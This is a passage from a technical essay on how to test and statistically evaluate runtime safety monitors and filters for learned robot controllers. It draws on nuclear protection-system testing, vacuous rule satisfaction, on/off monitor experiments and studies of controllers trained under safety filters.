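Engineers faced the same problem with nuclear reactors, whose protection systems stay idle for most of their lives but must shut the reactor down safely on demand. Littlewood and Wright describe a software-based protection system whose owner wanted to show statistically that it failed on no more than one demand in 1,000. This target was fairly modest because a simpler secondary system backed up the software-based one. The owner offered the statistical evidence to supplement the qualitative arguments the licence was based on.

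Instead of waiting for emergencies, the engineers planned a test of 5,000 simulated demands, with no failure allowed. For each demand, they first drew a type of event, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then details such as the size and position of the break. The probabilities were meant to match those of real operation. A run of 4,603 demands without a failure shows with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. A robot that meets one demand per 1,000 episodes would need about 4.6 million episodes to meet that many.

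Littlewood and Wright were mainly concerned with what should happen after a failed test. Suppose the system fails on its 1,000th demand and the engineers repair the fault. Littlewood and Wright keep the failure in the record rather than simply repeat the original test, because even a poor system will eventually pass if it can try often enough. The required total rises to 6,635 demands, so the repaired system must handle another 5,635 without a failure. They give no credit for the repair, because the removed fault may have contributed very little to the failure probability. They also admit that their model does not account for a repair that introduces a worse fault.

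They warn against treating the bound as the actual failure rate. If all failure probabilities are considered equally likely at the start, then after 4,602 demands without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next 46 demands is about 99%. For the next 1,000 demands, it is about 82%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a similar approach in which an automated platform feeds simulated input signals to a digital system and records when the system issues a trip signal. The results give an estimate of the system's probability of failure per demand.

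### Why driving alone is a slow test

Even the overall accident rate can take years of ordinary operation to establish. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this, and about 400 years to estimate its death rate to within 20%. A few million miles might be enough for injuries and crashes, which are more common, but Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety against deaths before release by test-driving alone.

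This calculation treats the vehicle as a single unit, but a developer might hope to save effort by testing the two factors of the accident equation separately. If the target is fewer than one accident per million episodes, demonstrating it directly takes about 3 million episodes without an accident. The target is also met if demands occur in fewer than one episode in 1,000 and the monitor misses fewer than one demand in 1,000, because the product of the two rates is then below one in a million. About 3,000 episodes without a demand, plus 3,000 simulated demands that the monitor handles correctly, would establish both bounds with a joint confidence of at least 90%.

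Terrosi and colleagues call this saving illusory because the monitor's coverage depends on the controller, so coverage measured with one version of the controller may not hold after further training. The simulated demands must also resemble those the controller actually creates.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

A similar problem arises in model checking, an automated method that checks whether all behaviours of a system's model satisfy a rule written in logic. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* uses a standard example, the rule that a system must eventually grant every request. A system that never receives a request satisfies this rule, even if it cannot issue grants. Computer scientists call this *vacuous satisfaction*.

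A run violates the rule "if a hazard is near, brake" only when a hazard is near and the robot does not brake. Every run without a nearby hazard therefore satisfies the rule, even if the robot has no monitor.

Model checkers can detect vacuous passes automatically. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that checks, for each passing rule, whether the model can reach a state in which the rule's condition holds. If it cannot, the tool reports the pass as vacuous. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), this check is now standard in commercial model checkers.

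Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the idea to test runs of physical systems. They argue that a run that never meets a rule's condition is not a useful test of the rule. In one example, a simulated automatic gearbox must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The gearbox never shifted into first gear in 1,994 of 2,000 runs. For two other rules, the condition was never met in 1,989 and 1,996 of 2,000 runs.

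Only six runs therefore tested the first-gear rule. Even if all six had passed and had been a random sample, they would show only that the failure rate is below 39%, at 95% confidence. Counting all 2,000 runs as tests would wrongly lower that bound to 0.15%.

Learned controllers can routinely pass vacuously, because training may teach them to avoid the condition that triggers a rule. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examined reinforcement-learning policies trained to follow such rules. In a taxi task, every training method produced policies that avoided the event that triggers a maintenance rule, so the rule never applied. In another example, 300 policies all satisfied their rule with certainty and earned the same reward, yet vacuous satisfaction appeared in roughly half. Because the pass rate alone could not separate the two groups, a test report on a monitor should state both how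 many runs passed and how many contained a demand.

### A distance reading that is one step old

The robot in the wall example drives at 1 m/s, needs 0.25 m to stop and should brake if the wall is less than 0.35 m away at any check. Suppose a software fault makes its monitor use the distance from the previous check, 0.1 s earlier. As the robot approaches the wall, each reading is 0.10 m too large.

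If the learned controller fails and keeps driving, the checks run as follows:

| True distance | Reading one step old | Correct monitor | Monitor with the old reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.60 m | passes the action | passes the action |
| 0.40 m | 0.50 m | passes the action | passes the action |
| 0.30 m | 0.40 m | brakes | passes the action |
| 0.20 m | 0.30 m | is already braking | brakes |

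The correct monitor stops the robot 5 cm from the wall. The faulty one starts to brake at a true distance of 0.20 m, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

Other starting positions do not help, because the old reading uses up the whole 0.10 m that the threshold allows for travel between checks. At full speed, the faulty monitor always starts to brake between 0.15 m and just under 0.25 m, which is too late. Its coverage for these demands is therefore zero, even though it intervenes every time.

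As long as the controller turns back at 0.8 m, the faulty monitor reads 0.90 m at that point and passes the action, as the correct one does. Engineers call this a *latent fault*, one that produces no symptom until the function is needed.

An engineer who compares the monitor's logged distances with an independent measurement, or checks the age of each reading, would still find the error during an ordinary approach. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, warn that fixed-step simulators and reports of average delay can both hide stale sensor readings. If one reading in a hundred is a step old, the average extra delay is only 1 millisecond, but the robot still hits the wall if the old reading is the one used for the check at 0.30 m.

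### What quiet runs do establish

Runs without a demand are a good way to measure false interventions. If 10,000 such runs contain no false interventions, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs should contain one under the same conditions. The measurement matters because even a rate that looks low can be a nuisance. In the simulated car of Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.5% of time steps with the early controller in light traffic. At ten steps per second, that is one false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

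Runs without any hazard can also expose faults in software that scores safety after a run. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) used a robot that never moved to test the scoring program of a safety leaderboard for vision-language-action policies. In one group of tasks, the program still reported that teapots had fallen in 86.7% of cases, but it made no such error with mugs. If the robot had moved, this error might have gone unnoticed, because some of the reported falls could have been real.

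A false-intervention rate of zero does not show that a monitor works, because a disconnected monitor also has a rate of zero. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, uses a monitor that detects safety violations in recorded runs. On two sets of successful human demonstrations, the monitor reported violation rates of 0.73% and 0.10%, compared with 6.6% and 0.8% for the learned policies. Human operators sometimes bump into fixtures or put objects down hard, so *SafeManip* treats a rate of exactly zero as a sign that the monitor is inert. This reasoning works because the demonstrations contain minor violations that a working monitor should detect, whereas a robot that always turns back at 0.8 m produces none.

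Timing is easier to measure than coverage because every check provides timing data. Ten thousand one-minute episodes with ten checks per second contain 6 million checks. From these, engineers can find how old the sensor readings are, how long the monitor takes and how often it misses its deadline. Singh and colleagues add that these measurements need to be taken under the computing load expected in use. Timings from an empty corridor may therefore not hold in a crowded one, where the monitor has more obstacles to process.

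Quiet runs can also show that the monitor starts, receives sensor data in the right format and passes the controller's actions to the motors. They do not show that a brake command would get through. Singh and colleagues describe a software stop that gives no independent protection because it has to wait in the same blocked message queue as everything else. They list the evidence that a runtime monitor needs, including records of its activations, results from deliberately injected violations and its response time. A run without interventions contains neither an activation nor a response to a violation.

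Finally, the logs record how close the robot comes to the monitor's limit. If an independent measurement shows that the robot never came closer than 0.8 m to the wall in 10,000 episodes, it probably reaches the 0.35 m threshold in fewer than about 3 episodes in 10,000 under those conditions. The same upper bound applies to the demand rate for this wall, because every demand involves crossing the threshold. If the closest approach falls to 0.45 m after a controller update, developers have a warning that demands may become more frequent, even though the monitor has still never intervened.

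## Experiments with the monitor switched on and off

Researchers can measure how often demands arise by running the same controller with the monitor switched off, because each demand then ends in an accident that they can count. If the monitor causes no accidents itself, the accident equation gives

accident rate with monitor off − accident rate with monitor on = demand rate × coverage.

The comparison measures coverage if the unmonitored runs contain many accidents. If accident rates are equal with and without the monitor, the comparison shows only that the product of demand rate and coverage is small, because demands were rare or coverage was low. Suppose researchers run 200 pairs of episodes, with and without the monitor, and both episodes in each pair end the same way. By the zero-failure formula, the monitor changes the outcome in fewer than about 1.5% of such episodes.

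### LabGuard on ordinary laboratory tasks

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with a simulated laboratory robot. Its system turns written safety rules into checks that run alongside the controller. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) becomes an entry listing the two substances, the actions concerned (pouring, transferring and mixing), the forbidden condition and the response (blocking the action). At each control step, the monitor selects the rules that apply to the proposed action and tests them against the recorded contents, volume and temperature of each container. A separate motion filter keeps the arm away from its joint limits and caps joint speeds at 80% of their maximum.

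The controller, ACT, had learned each task by imitating about 50 demonstrations. On 14 ordinary tasks, the complete safety layer intervened in 0.07% to 0.42% of control steps. Yang and colleagues call it "essentially a no-op" on tasks where the controller already succeeded almost every time. Five of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Success, layer off | Success, layer on | Steps with an intervention |
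|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing | 96.7% | 98.3% | 0.07% |
| Picking up | 94.3% | 95.0% | 0.12% |
| Pouring | 50.0% | 56.7% | 0.31% |
| Heating a liquid | 33.3% | 46.7% | 0.29% |
| Cleaning a beaker | 8.3% | 15.0% | 0.42% |

These intervention rates are percentages of control steps, not episodes. If an episode lasts 500 steps, a rate of 0.42% means about two altered steps per episode, and even 0.12% could mean an altered step in more than half of the episodes. The layer therefore changed some actions, although it had no effect on success.

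The differences in success are hard to interpret, partly because Yang and colleagues report 30 episodes per task in some places and 90 in another. Some averages fit neither number. For example, 85.0% success at stirring would mean 25.5 successful episodes out of 30 or 76.5 out of 90. With either number, the gain of 0.7 percentage points in picking up is less than one episode. The gain of 13.4 points in heating has a margin of error of about 25 points with 30 episodes and 14 points with 90, so it could be due to chance. But success rose in all 14 tasks. If the layer had no effect and each task were equally likely to improve or worsen, that would happen about once in 16,000 experiments. Something about the monitored runs probably helped, but it can't be identified from the success rates.

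The record of safety violations is weaker evidence still, because the layer itself logged them. It recorded 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode when it was on, but nothing recorded violations when it was off, so the two conditions cannot be compared. The log would also miss any hazard for which the layer has no rule. The entries do show that the checks ran and sometimes detected violations, so the layer was not completely inactive. Task success cannot replace the missing figure, because a robot can spill something and still finish its task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns against treating task success as direct evidence of safety.

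Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes when a general language model translated the rules, and in 23.8% when their specially trained system did. The robot had a monitor in both cases, so the difference does not show the effect of switching the monitor on.

### Seventy staged unsafe scenarios

Yang and colleagues replayed 100 scripted scenarios through the monitor, without a learned controller, to test what the rules would catch. Seventy were unsafe, covering seven kinds of hazard, and 30 were safe.

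| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 7 (10.0%) | 1 |
| Simple text patterns | 34 (48.6%) | 9 |
| Learned translation | 41 (58.6%) | 7 |
| Hand labels | 54 (77.1%) | 4 |

The scoring counted seven unsafe scenarios as caught even with no monitor. These are not demands as defined here, because they didn't need a monitor. If the other rows also count these seven as caught, the learned version handled 34 of the 63 actual demands, a coverage of 54%, and the hand-labelled version handled 47, or 75%.

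Sixteen scenarios involved hazards that none of the system's rule types could express, such as those that required tracking the heat released by a chemical reaction. Every version missed all 16, while the hand-labelled version caught the other 54. The learned version missed 29 scenarios in total. The additional 13 misses came from translation errors, so better translation could recover at most those 13.

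Neither gap would show up on ordinary tasks. If the translation leaves pouring out of a rule's list of actions, the monitor never applies that rule to a pour, but this matters only when the robot is about to pour the wrong chemicals together. The percentages depend on which scenarios Yang and colleagues scripted, so they do not predict coverage in a real laboratory.

### A pouring test built to go wrong

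Yang and colleagues then tested a weak controller in a pouring scenario designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, running 30 episodes for each version of the layer. With the full layer, successful episodes rose from 3 (10%) to 12 (40%). Violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and collisions from 1.9 to 0.5. The average episode lengthened from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds. If the layer had no effect on success, a gap in success this large would occur in fewer than 2% of such experiments.

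The layer intervened in 3.2% of steps, about ten times as often as in ordinary pouring. Most of the benefit came from the motion filter, which on its own raised success to 30% and cut violations to 0.9 per episode. The test therefore provides less evidence about the translated chemical rules than the overall result suggests.

In this test, Yang and colleagues compared violations with the layer on and off by scoring every recorded run afterwards with the same checker. The checker uses the same compiled rules as the running layer, although they describe it as independent of that layer. Both the 2.8 and the 0.6 therefore exclude any harm those rules don't cover.

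### Monitors compared at equal rejection rates

Stopping a robot more often can prevent accidents even if the stops are badly chosen. An on-off comparison can therefore make an overcautious monitor seem good at detecting unsafe actions. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by making different monitors reject the same share of actions.

Their controller proposes commands in batches of 16, each about one second of motion, and can generate a rough video of what each batch would do. Safe-Guard, a small network outside the controller, estimates the risk of each batch from that video, the camera views, the robot's state and the commands. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats towards the point where its last accepted batch began, and the controller proposes a new batch. Three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop.

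In 80 simulated trials with randomised scenes, hazardous events occurred in 27.5% of trials without a monitor and 10.0% with Safe-Guard. Rejecting batches at random, at the same rate as Safe-Guard, reduced the figure only to 25.0%, so most of Safe-Guard's benefit came from choosing the right batches to reject. Another learned monitor reduced it to 15.0%. Even a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the batches that caused a hazard when replayed, reduced it only to 3.8%. Some hazards begin only after an accepted batch has finished, for example when an object tips over after the robot has put it down.

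Shan and colleagues also tested a geometric layer, which compares the arm's planned path with the exact shapes of the objects in the simulator. It rejected a batch if the arm would come within 0.8 cm of an object outside an intended grasp, or if the commands would break a joint, speed or table limit. Each version ran in the same 400 trials, which Shan and colleagues sorted by the first hazardous event:

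| Monitor | Batches rejected | Trials with unintended contact | Trials with loss of support | All hazardous trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric layer | 6.8% | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Safe-Guard | 6.7% | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Either one | 6.7% | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The geometric layer removed 79% of the contact cases but only about 13% of the losses of support, which include slips, drops and early releases. The layer uses shapes and positions, and these are not enough to predict whether a grip will hold. In a test where the only hazard was a slipping cup, it would seem almost useless even though it was working as designed. On a real robot, it would also have to estimate the shapes from sensor data, which could make it less accurate.

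Safe-Guard reduced the hazardous trials from 108 to 39, a coverage of about 64%. A version that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch left 43. They replayed Safe-Guard's 39 remaining cases from saved simulator states and tested whether the hazard still occurred if the robot held still. In 22 cases, Safe-Guard had accepted a batch that directly caused the hazard. In another 12, the hazard occurred even if the robot held still, so an earlier accepted batch had led to it. Two hazards began during a retreat or protective stop, and the cause of the other three remained unclear.

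In 160 trials, Safe-Guard rejected 208 of about 3,850 batches, but replays showed that only 47 of the rejected batches would have caused a hazard. The other 161 rejections were false interventions, and each caused an average delay of 1.4 seconds. Counting every rejection as a prevented hazard would have given a total more than four times the actual number.

### Learned detectors that are rarely silent

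The wall monitor intervenes only when its inequality fails. A learned detector scores every step, and its designer must decide which scores count as a warning. Ordinary behaviour can also score high, so the detector may intervene often even when nothing is wrong.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) trains a simple classifier to recognise the last steps before a failure from the internal activations of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy. Mahato and Ren first tested it on failed episodes in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. The classifier scored a step shortly before failure higher than a step from another time in 97.2% of comparisons. These episodes started from the same states as the training episodes, so the result may not hold for episodes that start from other states.

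Despite this accuracy, the detector issued an average of 3.32 warnings per episode when the images were unaltered. Each warning replaced the controller's actions with a dummy action for a few steps. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 5% of scores from these same unaltered runs were above it, and two such scores in a row triggered a warning. This threshold made frequent warnings likely. A higher one would produce fewer warnings but could miss more failures.

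Some of the warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA succeeded in only 57 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. So 3.32 is a warning rate, not a false-alarm rate. To find the false-alarm rate, Mahato and Ren would have to count the warnings in episodes that had no failure and that they had not used to set the threshold.

Frequent interventions do not imply high coverage either. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a grasping task in which a learned filter intervened 18.4% of the time. Collisions fell from 76% of episodes to 46%, and success fell from 100% to 40%.

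### Four explanations of a null result

When an on-off comparison shows no difference in outcomes, four main explanations are possible. Researchers can often tell them apart if they log each proposed action, the action the motors executed, the age of the sensor data, the monitor's safety margin and the reason for any intervention. They also need a record of hazards from a source other than the monitor, and runs paired by starting state and random seed.

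| Explanation | Pattern in the logs |
|---|---|
| No demand arose | Every check ran on fresh data, the margins match independent measurements, and no harm occurred in the unmonitored runs. |
| The monitor was dead | Checks are missing, the data are stale, or an independent measurement crossed the limit without an intervention. |
| The monitor acted without changing the outcome | Executed actions differ from proposed ones, but both runs in each pair ended the same way. |
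| Benefit and harm cancelled | The monitor made some runs safe and a similar number unsafe, or it prevented harm but stopped the robot from finishing. |

Mahato and Ren ran into the problem of missing demands when they altered the colours in the camera images. None of the 100 episodes failed, so they could not calculate how well the detector recognised failures. The absence of failures was surprising because 43 of the 100 episodes with unaltered images had failed.

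A monitor can be ineffective for only part of a run. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* describes a filter that simulates each proposed action and checks for new safety violations, such as pushing an object more than 5 mm from its starting position. When the filter estimated object positions from camera images, the errors at 25% of decisions were large enough to make a limit appear already broken. The filter could not then flag a new violation of that limit, so it allowed actions that would cause one. An intervention log would show nothing unusual at those moments, but a log of the estimated positions would reveal the fault because it would contain a violation before the robot had moved.

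LabGuard's results for picking up objects fit the third explanation. The layer changed 0.12% of steps, and success differed by less than one episode. In another example, from the pouring test, its risk-scoring module intervened in 0.3% of steps when used alone and left success at 10%. Researchers cannot tell from the logs alone whether such interventions were unnecessary or too weak. They can find out by replaying the proposed action from the same state, as Shan and colleagues did with the rejected batches.

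*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket with an obstacle directly in its path. Over 20 trials per condition, adding a safety filter reduced the collision rate from 100% to 0, but it also reduced the controller's success at the task from 30% to 5%. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the training demonstrations did not cover, and the controller could not finish from there. As a result, the share of trials that were both safe and successful rose only from 0 to 5%, or one trial in 20. Judged by that measure alone, the filter would seem to have almost no effect, even though it prevented every collision.

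The average safety rate can also stay the same when individual outcomes change in opposite directions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* reports that, in one set of 200 paired runs, its filter changed 50 episodes from unsafe to safe and 3 from safe to unsafe. If it had changed 25 in each direction, the average safety rate would have been the same with and without the filter, even though a quarter of the outcomes had changed. A few pairs can also differ for reasons other than the filter's interventions. When the filter ran its calculations but did not act, safety still differed in 1 of 200 pairs, because small differences in the rendered images led to different actions.

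A monitor may have no effect for more than one reason at once. If no situation required it to intervene, it may also have been broken, and the logs would show only some of its possible faults. Researchers can look for the others by staging hazards and repeating the comparison with the monitor on and off.

Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on a real robot arm, with and without staged hazards. On five ordinary tasks, the robot succeeded in 151 of 200 trials with Safe-Guard off and 148 of 200 with it on, a difference that chance could easily explain. They then put a bottle in the arm's path, placed a cup near the table edge, or lowered the arm's target by 3 cm so that the arm would hit the table. Observers who did not know whether the monitor was on counted hazards in 43 of 60 trials without it and 6 of 60 with it. In 60 matching trials without a staged hazard, Safe-Guard raised three false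 alarms.

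## How training the controller changes what the monitor must catch

Shan and colleagues measured Safe-Guard's coverage with one version of one controller. Retraining that controller would change which hazards it encounters, and therefore what share of them Safe-Guard prevents. A controller may learn to stay so far from hazards that its monitor never intervenes. It may also learn to rely on the monitor's corrections and fail when they stop. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the monitor was running during training.

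### Training inside a filter

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which can cause collisions on a real robot. Developers can prevent these by running the monitor during training as well as afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not limit what the controller can learn, although many researchers expected it to.

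The theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the robot within the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure indefinitely. The barrier filter with α = 1 per second, which starts slowing the robot at 0.7 m, is not perfect because it also changes some safe actions.

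With a perfect filter, the theorem makes three claims:

1. The robot never fails during training, whatever actions the learning algorithm proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
3. A controller that is optimal with the filter in place, and keeps running through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best controller that never fails.

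The proof of the third claim uses the fact that the filter can output every safe action, because it passes safe proposals unchanged, and no unsafe ones. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action. Both problems then have the same equation for the highest achievable reward, and that equation has only one solution.

The theorem requires every training episode to start in the safe set and rewards to be bounded. Any conditions the learning algorithm needs for convergence, such as enough exploration, must also hold under the filter. Finally, the robot, its surroundings and the filter must not change over time, a requirement that a real robot can easily violate. In the simulations of *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), collisions occurred when the robot had weaker brakes or more mass than its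 monitor was set for. Updating the monitor's parameters eliminated the collisions.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter used the wall monitor's rule, passing an action if the car could still come to a stop afterwards. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs per task. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of danger, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Final performance with both filters matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. Neither filter was provably perfect, so the tests suggest that a good approximation can be enough, at least on these tasks.

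### Why a controller may come to depend on its filter

The theorem's guarantee applies only to the controller and the filter together, so the controller's own proposals may be unsafe even when the combination is optimal.

Suppose a barrier filter limits a robot's speed to twice its distance from the wall, so the limit at 0.2 m is 0.4 m/s. A controller that proposes 0.4 m/s and one that proposes 1 m/s both move the robot at 0.4 m/s and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the safe proposal. Researchers call this *action aliasing*. If someone later removes the filter, the first controller will still move the robot at 0.4 m/s at that distance, but the second will move it at 1 m/s.

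If an intervention reduces the controller's reward, for example because the monitor brakes the robot to a stop and it loses time, training will favour proposals that do not trigger the intervention. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) likewise lets the policy adapt to interventions without adding any safety term to the task reward. In both cases, the filter stays in place after training.

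Developers can also train the learned controller to respect safety limits itself. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) turns the backup controller's interventions into new training data for the learned controller. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, warn that a policy trained only under a filter may never learn the safety limit itself, so they add a reward for respecting the barrier condition. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime filter. They wanted to remove the filter partly because humanoids have little spare computing time and noisy estimates of their own state.

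### A drone in simulated mazes

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers trained with and without a safety layer, testing each one both with and without the layer. A simulated drone must fly through a maze to a goal without touching the walls. Every 0.1 seconds, a small neural network proposes a horizontal acceleration from laser distance readings, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint. The safety layer then checks whether this acceleration would keep the drone inside a mapped region of free space and, if not, changes it to a nearby value that would.

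The network learned by imitating an expert controller that could see the map. For one version, training compared the expert's action mainly with the safety layer's output, and for the other, directly with the network's proposal. Both versions started from the same weights and had the same number of training updates. The table shows how many of the 108 flights in each cell reached the goal and how many hit a wall. The rest ran out of time.

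| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer bypassed | Trained without layer, layer added | Trained without layer, no layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 / 0 | 78 / 6 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20,000 | 90 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| All (about 83,000) | 96 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

With all the data, adding the layer to a controller trained without it did not change the totals. When Findeisen and colleagues bypassed the layer for the controller trained with it, arrivals fell from 96 to 72. The extra failures were all timeouts, so this controller depended on the layer to make progress, not to avoid walls. An on-off comparison would therefore suggest that the same layer was useless with one controller and important with the other.

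The 108 flights in each cell are probably not independent trials. They came from six mazes, three training runs and six starting states, and every number in the table is a multiple of six, which suggests that the six starts for a given maze and training run usually succeeded or failed together. Each cell would then hold about 18 independent results, and the drop from 96 arrivals to 72 would be a drop from 16 to 12, small enough to be chance. But arrivals also fell at the other two training sizes, so the controller probably depends somewhat on the layer.

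With little training data, adding the layer only after training reduced arrivals from 90 to 60. In the flight that Findeisen and colleagues examined closely, the drone stopped at a bend. Its laser readings and waypoint then stopped changing, so the network repeated the same proposal and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The controller trained with the layer proposed a similar forward acceleration there but a different sideways one. Because the layer limits the two in combination, this proposal kept enough forward acceleration for the drone to move on.

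Bypassing the layer led to six wall contacts, all at one bend and all with the controller from one training run. In a larger test on 72 other narrow mazes, a controller trained on 10,000 examples without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all 18 collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal overall. If the 18 collisions were independent, the layer's miss rate in such cases would be below about 15% with 95% confidence. If they were instead three independent groups of six, the upper bound would rise to 63%.

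Although these contacts were few, the layer intervened often. Even with the full dataset, it corrected about two fifths of all proposals, compared with well under 1% of steps for LabGuard's layer on ordinary tasks. But the layer's condition is stricter than necessary, so a proposal can break it without leading to a collision. Of the proposals needing correction that Findeisen and colleagues examined, half lay no more than about 2% beyond the edge of the permitted region. Frequent intervention therefore does not necessarily mean frequent danger. Nor does it necessarily mean poor performance, since *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* reports configurations with more interventions but similar or better task results.

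Before the network had learned anything, every flight without the layer hit a wall. With the layer on, no flight hit a wall, but none reached the goal. The layer stayed the same throughout training, so the change in its apparent value came entirely from the controller. All of these flights were simulated, and the guarantee of clearance covers the drone's modelled motion, not gusts of wind.

### Copying the filter into the controller

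Some developers want a controller that no longer needs its filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gives computation time as a reason. The filter coordinates a whole team of robots, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, about a third of the time available. A learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, whatever the size of the team.

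They identify two obstacles to simply removing the filter after training. One is action aliasing, which can lead the learning algorithm to overvalue unsafe proposals. The other is that the filter prevents near-collisions during training, so the controller rarely sees the states in which it would most need to know what to do.

The method handles the two problems separately. To avoid aliasing, the controller learns only from the actions that the robots executed, after any correction. To fill the gap, the method generates artificial states in which robots are close to obstacles, walls or each other and moving towards them. The filter computes a safe action for each state, and the controller learns to imitate it. This second step is called *distillation*. No robot has to enter a dangerous state, because the filter can compute a safe action from a description of the state alone.

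Gadipudi and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and tested the resulting controllers without the filter. They trained each controller with three simulated robots and four obstacles, then also tested it with 16 robots and two obstacles. "SAC" is soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training method, all under the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
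|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

The SAC controller depended most on the filter, which had prevented every collision during training. Without the filter, robots collided in nearly every episode, yet every robot still reached its goal, so measuring task success alone would not have revealed the problem. Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions in the test with three robots but none in the test with 16, where the robots met crowded situations that were not in the data. Distillation had a larger effect in both tests.

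Controllers that sensed only their surroundings and ran without a filter had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six training settings. Versions that received the positions of everything in the scene did worse in the hardest settings, colliding in 7% to 8% of episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues also built a version of *CBF-RL* for comparison. It did about as well with a single robot but collided in 23% to 67% of episodes when several robots had inertia. Yang, Werner and colleagues designed *CBF-RL* for one robot, so this result mainly shows that it does not extend easily to teams. In hardware tests, small quadrotors running the distilled controllers completed 17 of 18 flights without contact.

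If the distilled controller violates the filter's barrier condition by at most ν at every step, meaning that it approaches a hazard at most ν faster than the filter would permit, the barrier function *h* never falls below −ν/α. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 m/s, for example, a robot can enter its safety margin by no more than 0.05 m, so it will not collide if the margin is wider than that. At a depth of 0.05 m, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 0.1 m/s, so a controller that falls short by 0.1 m/s still gets no closer.

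The bound holds for robots that can set their velocity directly. For robots with inertia, an extra term can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests there. Training also measures the controller's error only on the states it samples. To turn that error into a limit on collision probability, developers must assume that the sampled states cover those the robots will meet.

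A team could keep the filter as a monitor for a distilled controller, but the monitor would rarely act, and the two would no longer fail independently. If the filter overestimates how well the brakes work, as in the wall example, a controller that imitates it learns to drive on until it is too close to stop. The monitor then brakes too late because it has the same error.

### A better driver with a less effective monitor

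A monitor's coverage can change when the controller improves, even if the monitor plays no part in training. Terrosi and colleagues designed their simulated-car study, described in the discussion of accident rates, to look for this effect. They saved the controller at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor.

The researchers combined 150 trips through a simulated city with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, while the simulator recorded its actions. The researchers then replayed those actions with the monitor present. The monitor could raise alerts throughout but could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard,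 and the monitor would have received credit for avoiding a crash it had not detected.

In the default traffic, the five controllers crashed 0.95, 0.50, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.29 times per kilometre on their own. The monitor's coverage for them, in the same order, was 0.76, 0.76, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.57. The second and fifth controllers crashed least often, and the table compares them in all four traffic settings.

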